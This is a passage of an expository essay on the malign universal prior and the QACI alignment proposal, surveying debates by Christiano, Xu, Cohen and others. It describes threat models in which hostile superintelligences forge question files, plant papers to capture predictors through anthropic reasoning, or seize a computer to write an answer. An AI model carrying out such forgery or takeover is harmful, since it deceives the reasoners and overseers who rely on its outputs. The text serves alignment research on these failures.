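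A file of zeros is easily confused with other data, even without an adversary. Blank memory chips and unused regions of a disk contain long runs of zeros, as would an empty corner of the Game of Life. The rule that prefers early world-states makes this worse, because some run of zeros will almost always come before the intended one. The definition would then insert its question into a blank chip in a warehouse and look for the answer in a history where nobody had read the question. The universal prior also gives considerable weight to programs that print a million zeros without simulating any world, so a system explaining such a file would have little reason to think that anyone had made it.

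Famous texts lie between the two extremes. The first chapter of Genesis won't form by accident on another planet, but many copies exist on this one, and an agent that knows anything about human culture would guess it early. The text identifies Earth fairly well but gives almost no information about which computer the designers meant.

### Reading the file afterwards

Randomness makes the bits hard to predict before they exist, but once they are on Maria's disk, anyone who can read the disk can copy them at the first attempt. The QACI system can do this especially easily because its own goal contains the question file. Any later AI, or any civilisation with good archives, could also copy them. N / 2^n is irrelevant in these cases because nobody has to guess the bits.

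The preference for early states partly protects against these copyists. Suppose the real answer appears a week after the question and a forged one a million years after it. The forgery is about 52 million times as late, so the square rule cuts its weight by a factor of about 2.7 × 10^15, or 2^51. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, the forger can offset this with a copy that is 51 bits easier to describe. An AI that produces its forgery one year after the question needs an advantage of only about 11 bits.

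Leake and Persson intend the stricter rule to stop attackers from capturing the location with their own files. Under this rule, each pair of programs counts only its earliest match, which removes later copies that the same programs would also find. But a forger can store the copy in a different format, so that the programs that read it would never have found the original and the forgery is their earliest match.

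### Running every branch

Suppose the bits come from quantum events. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of such an event happens, each in its own branch, so every possible question file exists in some branch. An attacker who simulates our physics with all its branches therefore has every possible file, including the one with Maria's exact bits, and doesn't have to guess it or wait for access to it.

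The length of the file doesn't help. A description of the simulated file needs n bits to specify which of the 2^n branches to look in, but a description of Maria's file needs the same n bits, because our own physics produces all those branches too.

With the invented figures used earlier for a recording device, the laws take 200 bits to specify, Maria's computer takes another 30 to find, and the file has 1,000 random bits, so the true location takes 1,230 bits. A forger elsewhere under the same laws builds a device that takes only 25 bits to find. It fills a file by tossing quantum coins and surrounds the result with a fake interval. In most branches the file doesn't match Maria's. In the branches where it does, the forged location takes 200 + 25 + 1,000 = 1,225 bits, which makes it 32 times as probable as the real one. With a billion random bits, both totals would grow by the same amount,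 so the odds would still be 32 to 1.

The calculation about guesses correctly shows that, in a history that already contains Maria's file, guessers will almost never have produced a second copy. But it doesn't show whether the bits in the AI's history came from Maria's machine or the forger's. Either machine had a 2^−n chance of producing exactly those bits, so that factor cancels when comparing the two possibilities.

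The problem remains in a universe without chance events. The laws and starting conditions then determine the file, so the true description doesn't need the extra n bits, but anyone who runs the same laws from the same starting conditions can compute the file.

Leake's dialogue ends with a list of open problems, including whether many-worlds would let alien superintelligences forge any file or observation that humans could put together. Leake wanted someone who understands physics better to look at this question, and was not very confident in some of the underlying definitions.

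The observations help against the forger with the coins, which now has to match a copy of Wikipedia as well. Matching it by tossing coins takes roughly as many bits as the text occupies after the best possible compression. Earth's history presumably produces the text with fewer bits, because so many of the facts in it have common causes, though nobody has shown this. A simulator who runs Earth's history needs the same number of bits for the text as Earth does. The random file and the observations together therefore hinder attackers who have to match the data by luck, but they don't hinder simulators.

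### The ordering filter

Leake's main defence against forgeries made after the fact is to restrict the definition by time. The question has to come before the answer, and the answer has to come before the first instance of the AI, because an AI cannot place a file in its own past.

This rule excludes copies made after the launch, and because the file is random, no copy is likely to exist in our history before Maria makes it. With a file of zeros, the rule would accomplish very little, since false matches exist long before the AI.

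The filter also depends on recognising the AI, which is another problem of locating something. The AI's code is a risky marker because the designers will have written it before the launch. Leake and Persson even suggest including it in the observations, the first of which predates the question. If the definition treated the first copy of the code as the first instance of the AI, it would exclude Maria's week and everything after it. A safer marker would be a random file that the designers create at launch.

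The filter works against the QACI system's own forgeries as long as the marker works. It works equally well against an archivist who reads the question file a century later and plants copies in our world.

It gives no protection against an AI that somebody else launches during Maria's week. That AI could seize her computer and write her answer for her, in the right order and before the QACI system exists. This may be very unlikely in any one week, but QACI could use an enormous number of weeks. If the chance is one in a million per week, and the reflection takes a million weeks that vary independently, the chance of at least one such takeover is about 63%. Redundancy may not help here as it does with the truck, because a superintelligence that controls one answer could write it to manipulate every Maria who reads it. Leake lists this as another unsolved problem.

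Simulators are harder to classify because the filter's result depends on where they live. If they live in the far future of our own universe, the original AI came first, so the filter rules out their simulation. If they live in a universe that never contained an original Earth, the simulated AI is the first instance there. The simulated question, answer and AI all appear in the proper order, so the filter accepts them. The forger with the quantum coins can also stage events in the proper order.

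The formalization is weaker than the filter in one respect. It requires the question, but not the answer, to come before the second observation, and it does not locate the AI. Only the preference for early states keeps the answer close to the question. Leake and Persson considered tying the locations to the AI's action or to its running code, but were not convinced that this would help much with the failures that worried them. Leake later looked for a prior that would be harder for forgers to exploit.

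### Short prompts to predictors

A predictor is an AI that only estimates what will come next in data such as text or camera images. Designers could use a very capable predictor for alignment research by giving it the opening of a document that doesn't exist yet, such as a line saying that researchers published the following solution to the alignment problem in 2050. The predictor then writes the rest. The prompt is meant as a pointer to an honest paper by competent people.

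Many other documents could begin with the same line. A hostile AI that controls the world of 2050 could anticipate that people in the past would try this. For every plausible version of the prompt, it could write papers that begin with that version and continue with harmful instructions. If the AI can narrow the plausible versions down to about a trillion, or 2^40, then 10^15 forged papers would be enough for about 900 per version.

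The forged papers matter only because the predictor estimates which documents the future will contain. If it predicts that a hostile AI will probably win and would write these papers, a harmful continuation may be its best estimate. Whether 900 copies count for more than one depends on how the predictor treats copies. If it treats its input as a random draw from all documents with that opening, the forger gains from every copy it adds. If it has to describe each document and number the copies, the rule for copies applies and the extra ones add nothing. A friendly AI in 2050 could answer the same prompts with good papers, so the prediction would depend heavily on which AI the predictor expects to win.

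In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call the version with simulations anthropic capture. Their predictor has a specific physical model of the "cameras" that supply its data, and predicts what they will see. A malign superintelligence in the future could run many simulations of this predictor. If the predictor calculates that it may be in one of them, it has to account for the possibility that the simulation's operators will change the simulated world at any moment, and they can steer its output almost wherever they like. A model that only continues patterns in text, without modeling where the text comes from, would not be vulnerable to this attack.

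To get predictions about a future with no hostile AI, the designers could tell the predictor to assume some fortunate event and then ask what researchers wrote afterwards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the probability of being in a simulation limits how unlikely the assumed event can safely be. Suppose the predictor initially puts the chance that it is in a simulation at one in a million, and the event has a one-in-a-billion chance. If the operators of a simulation would always arrange that event, the odds after assuming it are 1,000 to 1 that the predictor is in a simulation. The possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists sets a similar limit.

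Physical randomness doesn't remove this limit. If the designers have the predictor assume that a true random number generator produced exactly the value they hoped for, the coincidence itself suggests a simulation. QACI finds the question file using its real, random contents, and only then considers a world in which that gigabyte of random bits reads as a plain question. Such a world seems just as suspicious, but the strange contents don't affect the weights of the candidate locations because the file has already been found.

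The ordering filter is of little use for predictors that receive a prompt of this kind. The designers could require text that humans wrote before the first superintelligence, but a paper from 2050 is attractive because much more research will have been done by then, and a hostile AI may exist by then too. They could instead ask what a good team would write in the next few months, which is safer but yields less. Including a date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the predictor will treat it as the true date. If the prompt gives the year as 2030, the predictor may still consider the possibility that the year is really 2021, or much later, and that someone is simulating 2030.

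Longer prompts are harder to guess. Pages of obscure context from many sources could create far more possibilities than any forger could cover. This helps most against agents who have never had access to our records, such as those in another universe, who would first have to work out that we exist. A hostile AI that grew out of our own history might not need to guess, because it could have the prompt on file, along with the predictor's code and perhaps brain scans of the people who wrote it.

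## Why agents in other universes might gain weight in a simplicity prior

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that agents in another universe could gain a great deal of influence over anyone who made decisions with the universal prior, even though they have no records of our universe to copy and nothing they do can reach us. People have disagreed about the argument ever since. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists ten from 2018 to 2025. One of them, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, describes a reader who had never been able to make sense of it.

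Christiano's example is a camera attached to an AI. Its builders collect the bits it produces, condition the universal prior on them, and use the resulting predictions to make economically important decisions. They hope the prior will favour the true explanation, that the bits come from this camera on this planet under our laws of physics. Christiano's case for a rival explanation has five premises:

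1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of those universes, agents with goals evolve and gradually gain control of much of what happens.
3. Some of these agents work out that a short program generates their universe, so their behaviour feeds into a prior that reasoners elsewhere may use.
4. Some of them want to use this influence, because controlling a reasoner's predictions gives them a say in its decisions.
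5. They output accurate predictions of the reasoner's data until a decision comes up that matters to them, and then they deviate.

If the premises are true, agents with their own goals make up some part of the prior. Christiano thought they were probably the largest part, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses the prior for a decision that matters. This stronger claim also depends on how long the agents' program is compared with the true explanation, including its output channel and the anthropic update.

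### The premise and the conclusion

In 2018, Vlad Mikulik restated the argument using a single premise. He assumes that for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string takes fewer bits to specify than the string's intended generator, meaning the kind of program we would want the prior to find. For the camera, the intended generator would simulate our universe, or an approximation to it, and read the signal at the right place. Mikulik concludes that most of the prior probability of those strings comes from the program that contains the reasoner.

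The conclusion follows if the difference in length is large enough. If the difference were only one bit, two intended generators of 501 bits would together have the same prior weight as a reasoner's program of 500 bits. There may be many intended generators of similar length, so the reasoner's program has to be shorter by more than a few bits.

The premise is about "some strings", so a single example would make it true. It doesn't imply that the data from any real camera are such a string. Mikulik thought the effect was plausibly real, but he doubted that it affects most strings and did not think simulated agents quite dominate the prior as a whole.

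The conclusion also doesn't imply that the reasoner's prediction is wrong. To show that, we need to compare two strings that begin the same way: S, which continues as the camera's data really will, and S′, which continues differently. An agent can mislead the people using the camera by making S′ more probable. Other agents may prefer to make S more probable, and Mikulik didn't know which side would have more weight. Either way, the prediction would depend on what the agents wanted, so the people using it would learn little about their own world.

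### A programming language with an escape route

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show how the shortest program for something can take a roundabout route. Python^10 is Python with an extra rule. Outside quotation marks, the computer replaces each run of ten identical letters or digits with a single copy and deletes every other letter or digit. It then runs the result as ordinary Python.

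A program with a thousand letters and digits outside quotation marks would therefore need ten thousand. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code. The programmer can write exec in the tenfold form, which takes 40 characters, and put the original program inside the quotation marks. The total is a little over a thousand characters. For nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is a Python program run through exec. Any security feature that python^10 has and Python lacks is useless, because the shortest programs bypass it.

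Under the universal prior, the shortest program that predicts events in our universe could work by simulating a different one. Xu describes four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates her and her immediate surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates our universe from the beginning and finds her in it. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what she types in their simulation. Simulating our whole universe may take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, because the universe probably had simpler initial conditions, although finding her in it takes more. If the other universe is simpler still, the fourth program could be the shortest. The inhabitants of that universe would then control the prediction, because they could change what she types in their simulation.

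The analogy makes it plausible that a short description could involve agents nobody had in mind. But Python's built-in exec command gives access to the whole language in 40 characters, and there is no such command for reaching a universe that simulates ours. A description that goes through the other universe is shorter only if specifying that universe and how to read the right data out of it takes fewer bits than specifying our own universe and the person's place in it.

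### The Game of Life estimate

Xu estimated the length of a program that simulates a universe with agents, using Conway's Game of Life. The estimate has three parts.

| Part of the program | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes, or about 4 bytes of actual information | An existing program; others take 32, 39 or 96 bytes |
| A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | A guess that it fits in a square of 8 by 8 cells |
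| A rule for reading out data | 2 bytes | A guess that one easily named cell is enough |

The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gave a range of 10 to 1,000. Only the figure for the rules comes from programs people have written, and it depends heavily on the programming language. Xu used the smallest figure because agents can concentrate on reasoners whose universal machine gives the agents' universe a short description.

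*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defences of the prior are in tension. One is that its different versions converge as data accumulate, and the other is that people can use a computable approximation. Convergence doesn't help with Xu's estimate, because collecting more data doesn't shorten a program.

The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the most speculative part of the estimate. Xu, who does not claim to be an expert, points out that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 pattern produces it. However, instead of starting from a small pattern, a program could fill the grid with the binary digits of π, which take little code to generate and look random, and run until life appears somewhere. The total could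 therefore be roughly right even if the guess about the pattern is wrong. The estimate also allows 2 bytes for reading out data, on the assumption that the agents can control a cell that takes almost no information to specify.

Xu compares the total with a guess of about a million bytes for the conditioning information, meaning the observations showing that someone is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. By this estimate, any program that fits the observations must be at least a million bytes long. At most 1,000 of those bytes are needed to specify a universe with agents, and the rest can specify a universe whose agents care about this decision. Xu admits "some cart-horse issues" with this figure.

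The comparison seems to wrongly use the size of a record as its description length. A million bytes of observations could come from a much shorter program, such as one that simulates simple laws of physics and reads the data from one place. Christiano expected the natural description of the camera's data to be much shorter than existing compression methods could achieve, but long enough that a rival description could be shorter still. If the natural description took 300 bytes, the rival could easily be shorter with a 16-byte universe, but could not be shorter with a 1,000-byte one. Xu's range spans 7,920 bits, which is far too wide to show whether the rival would be shorter.

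Other estimates are lower than Xu's 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Christiano thought that, among programs that do anything interesting, the agents' share of the weight could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. A critic who went through Christiano's post line by line allowed about 18 bits for the appearance of agents, with a range of 10 to 50. These figures are all judgements, but all of them imply that a universe with agents can have a short description. That is plausible, since our own universe may be an example.

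### How the agents would find out, and whether anyone is listening

Christiano illustrated the argument with a story in which our own descendants are the agents. After billions of years of physics, they discover that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with 22 states could generate their universe. They have also simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and found that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They see this type of machine as a product of how computer science happens to develop, with no special importance in physics, so they take their discovery as a clue that they may exist in the imagination of someone reasoning about such a prior. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to influencing that person, and never learn whether it worked.

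Influencing the prior only makes sense for these agents if someone uses it to make decisions, and Mikulik's main doubt was about this point, since nobody can compute the prior. Agents who don't expect anyone to act on the true prior have little reason to put much effort into influencing it, although a few might do so by mistake. Christiano had in mind AI systems that reason abstractly about the prior and act on their best guesses about it, which doesn't require running all its programs.

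Xu considers what happens if everyone works out that the prior is malign. If we refuse to use it for that reason, other civilisations may refuse too, and then nobody would have a motive to influence it. This protection fails if some civilisation doesn't notice the danger. For example, a civilisation with vast computing power might start using a close approximation to the prior to make decisions as soon as someone discovered it.

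One review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* criticizes the debate for leaving out the numbers that matter most: how many universes full of agents, and how many users of the prior, there are in the programs below a given length. The users must live in universes that allow huge computations, so some programs could contain both agents and users. The criticism is fair, because without even a rough count we can't tell whether a typical user of the prior would attract any agents' attention.

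### Whether the influence is worth the cost

The universal prior doesn't penalise a program for running a long time, but the computation uses resources from the agents' own universe. They would have to simulate many other universes, find the people who use the prior, work out what data those people receive, and choose which of their decisions are worth influencing. An early critic suggested that the agents might prefer to use the computing power for something else they value, such as running happy copies of themselves.

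Much of this effort would be the same however many reasoners the agents hoped to influence. Christiano added that they could do the calculation once and then output the results in many ways. Some universes will also have much more computing power than others, and their inhabitants may need only a small fraction of it to simulate smaller worlds like ours. The argument only requires that some civilisations with short descriptions consider the project worthwhile.

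The objection is stronger when accurate prediction depends on the exact details of history. What a person types next may depend on a conversation she had years ago, and an approximate simulation would get that wrong. Christiano accepted that exact simulations might take so much computation that the true prior would be harmless once someone conditioned it on real data. He didn't think this would protect an AI that merely reasons about the prior, because the AI would be no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation matched history exactly.

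Agents could also hold a lottery, going ahead with a probability of 1% and otherwise spending their resources on other things. This divides both the resources they expect to commit and the weight of the programs in which they act by 100, a loss of about 7 bits of weight. The critic with the 18-bit estimate replied that this is not a better deal. If a pair of shoes costs more than you want to pay, a 1% chance of buying them reduces the expected price, but it reduces your chance of getting the shoes just as much.

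Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the agents' program starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true explanation, which gives the agents 99.9% of the total. After the lottery, they have 10 times the weight of the true explanation, which is still 91% of the total, and they use only a hundredth of the resources. This works only because they started far ahead. If the two explanations had started with equal weight, the lottery would have cut the agents' share from 50% to about 1%. We therefore can't use the lottery to show that the agents' program starts with more weight than the true explanation.

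The two also disagreed about how many agents would try. Christiano pointed out that a strategy adopted by one civilisation in a thousand carries a penalty of only about 10 bits. The critic estimated 15 bits for the decision to influence the prior and 5 more for the decision to deviate, so about one civilisation in a million would do both. Christiano found that fraction surprisingly low, but not indefensible.

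### Whether rival agents cancel out

Civilisations will want different things, so for each one that wants to raise a prediction, there may be another that wants to lower it. If they expect to cancel each other out, they may not try to influence it.

Xu gives several reasons to doubt this. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one civilisation may outweigh all the others. If its program is 10 bits shorter than each of a hundred rivals' programs, it has about ten times their combined weight. Civilisations with different values will also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over any particular decision.

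Even a hundred equally matched rivals could each act with a probability of 1% and expect about a hundredth of the gains. But if they decided independently, there would be only a 37% chance that exactly one acted, with a 37% chance that none did and a 26% chance that two or more acted and got in each other's way. A joint lottery with one winner would solve this problem, but civilisations that can't communicate would have to agree on it through acausal trade. Christiano expected civilisations to make bargains of this kind early in their history, and acknowledged that few people shared his confidence.

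The objection also has a weakness that doesn't depend on whether the agents coordinate. Opposing manipulations don't restore the correct prediction, even when they cancel each other out. Suppose the true explanation gives the next bit a 99% chance of being 1. One group of agents, with 500 times the weight of the true explanation, predicts a 1 with certainty, and another group with the same weight as the first predicts a 0 with certainty. The combined prediction is almost exactly 50%, because the true explanation has too little weight to affect it much.

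Christiano argued that competition limits the agents' effort without making the prior safe. As more civilisations join in, each gains less, until joining isn't worthwhile. But if manipulators held only a small share of the weight, newcomers could still gain a lot of influence. He therefore expected civilisations to stop joining only when manipulators already held most of the weight. This assumes that joining takes few resources, so it depends on the answer to the objection about resources.

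### Why turning malign doesn't make the program longer

Suppose one program always predicts the camera's output correctly, and another does so for a million bits and then starts making misleading predictions. The second program seems to need everything in the first, plus an instruction to switch. That would make it longer, so a simplicity prior would give it less weight.

This is correct when someone builds the misleading program out of the honest one. If a programmer adds a 30-bit instruction that makes a 500-bit predictor give false predictions about important decisions, the new program has about a billionth of the original's weight.

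The program in Christiano's argument contains no such instruction. It runs a simple cellular automaton, a grid like the Game of Life, and from some step onwards outputs the value of one location at regular intervals. Agents evolve as the program runs, work out what a reasoner elsewhere will observe, and make the chosen location display it. Later they decide to display something else. That decision follows from the automaton's rules, just as their evolution did, so it adds nothing to the length of the code. A programmer would have to lengthen the code to keep the agents honest.

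A program that simulates the whole universe may be shorter than one that simulates only part of it, because it needs only the laws and the initial conditions. Christiano made this point to a commenter who had objected that a program must contain enough information about our world to get its early predictions right, plus something extra for the manipulation. He compared the objection to arguing that the shortest program for simulating the universe must be longer than the shortest one for simulating the Earth in 1997, because the universe includes the Earth in 1997. The commenter reread the original post and withdrew the objection.

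Christiano's reply shows only that the agents' decision to deviate adds no code to the automaton's program, not that the program is shorter than the true explanation. The decision can still reduce the agents' weight if few civilisations deviate, because some will predict honestly forever and their programs may be just as short. The critic's 5 bits for deviating mean that only one in 32 of the civilisations that try to influence the prior would eventually mislead anyone.

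The critic thought that the other 31 would be trying to survive. They might believe that someone is running their universe because its output matches a stream of data, and that the run will end as soon as the output is wrong. In that case, they would expect to die if they misled the reasoner. Christiano replied that nobody runs all the programs in the universal prior. The reasoner only draws conclusions about them, so the agents have no simulation to keep going. But then the agents can gain only if the reasoner's conclusions depend on what they would really choose, as Anna's conclusions depended on Ben's decision. If few agents act on this kind of connection, their weight falls. Christiano accepted that the argument fails if none do.

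### Decisions without feedback

Agents that deviate lose weight when the reasoner sees that they were wrong, even if deviating takes no extra code. Another review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that, with enough data, this loss of weight removes the problem. It relies on a guarantee like Sterkenburg's for mixtures of predictors, under which malign agents in a computable world can't keep their influence while predicting worse than an honest program.

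The review points out that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain a reasoner with the universal prior, or that react to such a reasoner's predictions. These worlds aren't computable, because the prior isn't. The review concludes that malign agents can take over only in environments where the prior was already known to work badly. A better theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about should remove the problem, according to the review.

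Christiano disagreed, arguing that the agents need only recognise some important decisions on which the reasoner gets no feedback. They can predict everything else correctly, so no amount of other data will reduce their weight relative to the true explanation. The guarantee still allows a few bad predictions, and one may be enough if it leads to an irreversible decision.

The reviewer replied that the designers can give feedback before they rely on the system, by training it on examples, if they can tell which answer is right for every class of decision that an agent could recognise. Christiano agreed that this could work if the designers also find the relevant cases in advance. If they miss one, the system may first encounter it in use, and the designers may not survive to correct the mistake.

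## Whether the attacker's explanation is shorter than the true one

If agents mislead a reasoner only where it gets no feedback, their explanation keeps its initial weight relative to the true one. Their influence therefore depends on whether a program that runs their universe and reads what they have chosen to write is shorter than one that runs our universe and reads a particular camera.

### The two totals

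Each program has to contain, or imply, everything in its column:

| The true explanation | The attacker's explanation |
|---|---|
| Our laws of physics and starting conditions | Simple laws and starting conditions that lead to agents |
| The camera's place and time, and its branch of quantum history | An output channel that the agents can control |
| A way to turn the camera's signal into bits | The agents' decisions to try this and, later, to mislead |
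| | The choice of this camera's data, out of all the data the agents could imitate |

The laws of physics are probably a small part of the true explanation. A forum user called interstice guessed that they take a few hundred bits, while the place, the branch and the method of reading the input together take more than 10,000. Nobody has calculated these figures, but some parts are easy to estimate. Picking one planet out of 10^24 takes about 80 bits, and picking one millisecond since the Big Bang takes about 69. The program still has to find the camera on the planet, and every chance quantum event that shows up in the data adds more bits.

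Most parts of the attacker's explanation look short compared with the true one. Xu's estimate for the Game of Life, for instance, was 128 bits. But specifying the target can take about as many bits as the entire true explanation.

The agents could influence many reasoners, but a single channel can carry only one stream of data at a time. Their program has many variants, with slightly different starting patterns or channels, and they can put different data on each. If they divide the variants evenly among 2^50 streams, only one variant in 2^50 carries our stream, which adds 50 bits to the length of their explanation. A civilisation that puts the same stream on every variant avoids the extra 50 bits, but that stream will almost certainly be another reasoner's.

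Let T be the length of the true explanation and C the combined length of the first three items in the attacker's explanation. If the agents gave every possible stream the weight that its true explanation gives it, choosing ours would take T bits. The attacker's explanation would then have length C + T, which is always longer than T. The agents can shorten it only by leaving out streams they don't care about and giving more weight to the rest. If this shortens it by A bits for our stream, its length is C + T − A, which is less than T when A is greater than C.

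This accounting follows a remark by Michael Cohen, who critiqued Christiano's post line by line in 2021. He noticed that the length of the camera's description appears on both sides, so it cancels. A long description therefore doesn't help the attackers by itself. It only raises the upper limit on A, because the agents can't shorten a stream's description by more than its full length.

### The anthropic update

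Christiano calls saving A the anthropic update. Suppose a prior gives equal weight to 1,024 streams, and someone will use just one of them for an important decision. A predictor that has to do reasonably well on all of them can give each only 1/1,024 of its weight, which adds 10 bits to the description of any one stream. Agents who care only about the important decision can put all their weight on that stream and save the 10 bits, because they don't mind predicting the other 1,023 terribly.

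Xu uses this point to answer the objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible distributions of data. The agents don't need to beat it on all of them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours any given group of agents. The agents save 20 to 30 bits by ignoring the other universes. Xu also conservatively guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves another 10 bits. The total, A, is about 30 to 40 bits.

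Is that enough? If C is 128 bits, as in the Game of Life estimate, the true explanation is shorter by 88 to 98 bits, and the agents have practically no influence. If C is only 20 to 30 bits, which is what Christiano's estimate of the agents' initial weight comes to, the attackers are somewhere between level and 20 bits ahead. (Christiano's figure leaves out the bits it takes to get past programs that do nothing interesting, so it is somewhat generous to the agents.)

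Xu's two factors probably understate the saving. They leave out the bits saved by narrowing all the places in a universe that a program could read to the few where someone is collecting data for a decision. Nobody is doing that in most places, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so agents looking for decisions to influence can ignore them. If one planet in a billion develops life, skipping the lifeless ones saves about 30 bits on the choice of planet alone.

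Xu's figure of a million bytes for the conditioning information is in effect another estimate of A, but it is far above the ceiling if the true explanation takes something like 10,000 bits. The published guesses therefore allow A to be anywhere from about 40 to about 10,000 bits. The attackers would be ahead over most of that range, but a range this wide mainly shows that nobody knows what A is.

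Christiano's original case for the update doesn't depend on any of these numbers. It uses the distribution q of all the data that people feed into the universal prior when they make important decisions. On average over those people, no predictor can have a lower logarithmic loss than q. Agents who output samples from q will therefore tend to gain weight as the data come in, on average across everyone they are trying to influence. An explanation built for one camera can still predict that camera's data better than they do, but it needs extra bits to specify that camera.

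### Finding a channel

In 2018, a critic posting as X4vier, whose objections are indexed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, asked why the agents' explanation should be any shorter than the true one. Christiano had argued that the true explanation is long because reading bits out of a universe is awkward, but the agents' program has to do this too. X4vier thought the argument needed a strong asymmetry between the two explanations, since specifying how to read the right data takes up nearly all of the true explanation's length.

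Christiano gave three sources of asymmetry between the two explanations. The agents can use whichever channel is least awkward, while the true explanation has to use the camera, wherever it is. The agents also get the anthropic update, including what they can infer about the choice of prior. And they can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define "important". X4vier accepted this reply.

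To choose a channel, the agents would work out the shortest description of their own universe, list the ways of reading bits from it, and favour the shortest of these. In a cellular automaton that starts with a single live cell, that cell's location is an obvious candidate. Xu's example of a bad choice is a rule that reports every hour from the year 2100 whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control that channel fairly easily, but the rule is so long that it would carry almost no weight.

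The agents may be unable to control the simplest channels. A rule that reads a cell from the first step will output a great deal before any agents evolve, and nearly all of that output will disagree with our camera. In a universe like ours, most regions are also too far away for any one civilisation to affect. Christiano replied that the true explanation has the same difficulty, because the camera's record also starts late and in an inconvenient place. The agents' channel only has to be simple compared with other ways of predicting the data equally well.

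Starting late need not add many bits to the explanation, since a number like 10^100 takes few bits to write. But the agents would have to be ready at one of the few late times that have short descriptions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, with the worry that pointing to very late times may still take too many bits. A commenter on Xu's post suggested a way round this. The program could check one spot for a short trigger pattern and begin reading when the pattern appears, so the agents could take as long as they like to prepare. The pattern must not appear by accident. If the spot is full of random activity, a pattern that stays absent for about a trillion readings needs about 40 bits, so the agents would do better with a spot that stays blank until they write on it.

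The agents may also be unable to write their output fast enough. A short rule might sample a cell at every tick of the universe's clock, faster than any machine inside that universe could rewrite it. The agents could calculate their output beforehand, but if physics doesn't allow such fast changes, they will still have to use a slower channel, which has a longer description.

### Whether the agents can know their channel

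Cohen thought all this assumed that the agents knew things they could never know. He pictured their universe as a Turing machine with several tapes. The agents live on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its output on a separate tape and never reads it back, so the output can't affect the agents or give them evidence about what is written there. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0 there. A region of the agents' world is therefore no more likely to be the source of the output just because it looks special to them.

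He went further and argued that a simple-looking region is the last place the agents should try. Suppose their machine has matched a long record of data and still has a high weight. If its output came from a quiet, simple region, some much simpler machine could probably have produced the same output and taken that weight. The agents should then expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world. To change those, they would have to rearrange their whole society rather than just set aside a small site.

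Christiano replied with the story about our descendants, who don't need to know which channel is right. They guess, and only the variants of their program in which the guess is correct count towards their influence. They use channels that haven't produced any output yet, just as a camera produces nothing until someone builds it. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of the true explanation too, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

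Cohen then estimated how much the agents don't know, using the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape, where each tape shows a 0 or a 1. That makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations, and in each of them the machine can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. There are therefore 3^80 possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38. Even if the agents know everything else about the machine, guessing the rule takes about 127 bits. Intelligence doesn't help, because nobody can guess a random value using fewer bits on average than its entropy, which measures how uncertain it is.

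Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would guess at all. A sensible gambler choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 wouldn't toss a coin, decide that the gamble will yield 1, and act on that. Christiano's story seemed to require something similar at each stage, with the agents picking one output rule by chance and then working hard on the assumption that it was true. Each lapse might add only a few bits to the explanation, but Cohen thought that after enough of them, the agents' goals would explain little of their behaviour.

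Christiano answered that none of those 3^80 rules reads a camera. To read the magnetisation of one piece of a hard drive as it moves through space, the machine needs many extra states beyond the ones that run the physics. A fair comparison has to include all the ways of adding states. Most produce junk. A tiny fraction read a particular camera on Earth, and another fraction read something an advanced civilisation could control. Christiano thought the second fraction was far larger.

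His example was again the Game of Life. A file on a hard drive would be a pattern of patterns, scattered over cells that were never meant to be read directly. Agents who understood the physics could write the same data into one cell over consecutive steps. They could make many copies, or use the region where the first live cells were, since regions far from any landmark must get less and less weight for the total to stay finite. They could also use many encodings at once, so they wouldn't have to guess the whole rule. If their efforts would succeed under one rule in a million, specifying such a rule adds about 20 bits to their explanation, whatever the total number of rules.

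Christiano conceded two disadvantages. The agents come later in history than the camera, and their world has more interesting things for a program to read by mistake. He thought both were small. As a rough test, he suggested comparing the fraction of their universe that the agents devote to influencing the prior with the fraction of ours that we devote to cameras. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that Christiano couldn't beat with a simpler rule for reading something the agents control. Cohen didn't offer one and turned to a different comparison.

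Agents can push a prediction in a chosen direction even if they don't know how a program will read their message. Suppose our camera has recorded 010…011 and the agents want us to expect a 1 next. They broadcast 010…0111 as a series of high-energy photons, with one frequency for each kind of bit. If a program reads the frequencies the wrong way round, it outputs 101…1000. That disagrees with our camera from the first bit, so the program gets no weight. Of the programs that read the message, only those that read it as the agents intended keep any weight, so a wrong guess wastes the agents' effort but can't make us expect a 0.

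This seems to answer the strongest version of Cohen's claim. He accepted that the agents are not completely ignorant, because writing a particular thousand-bit string in their world makes it more likely that the output contains that string. He still thought their control would be very slight and imprecise.

### Making the update without agents

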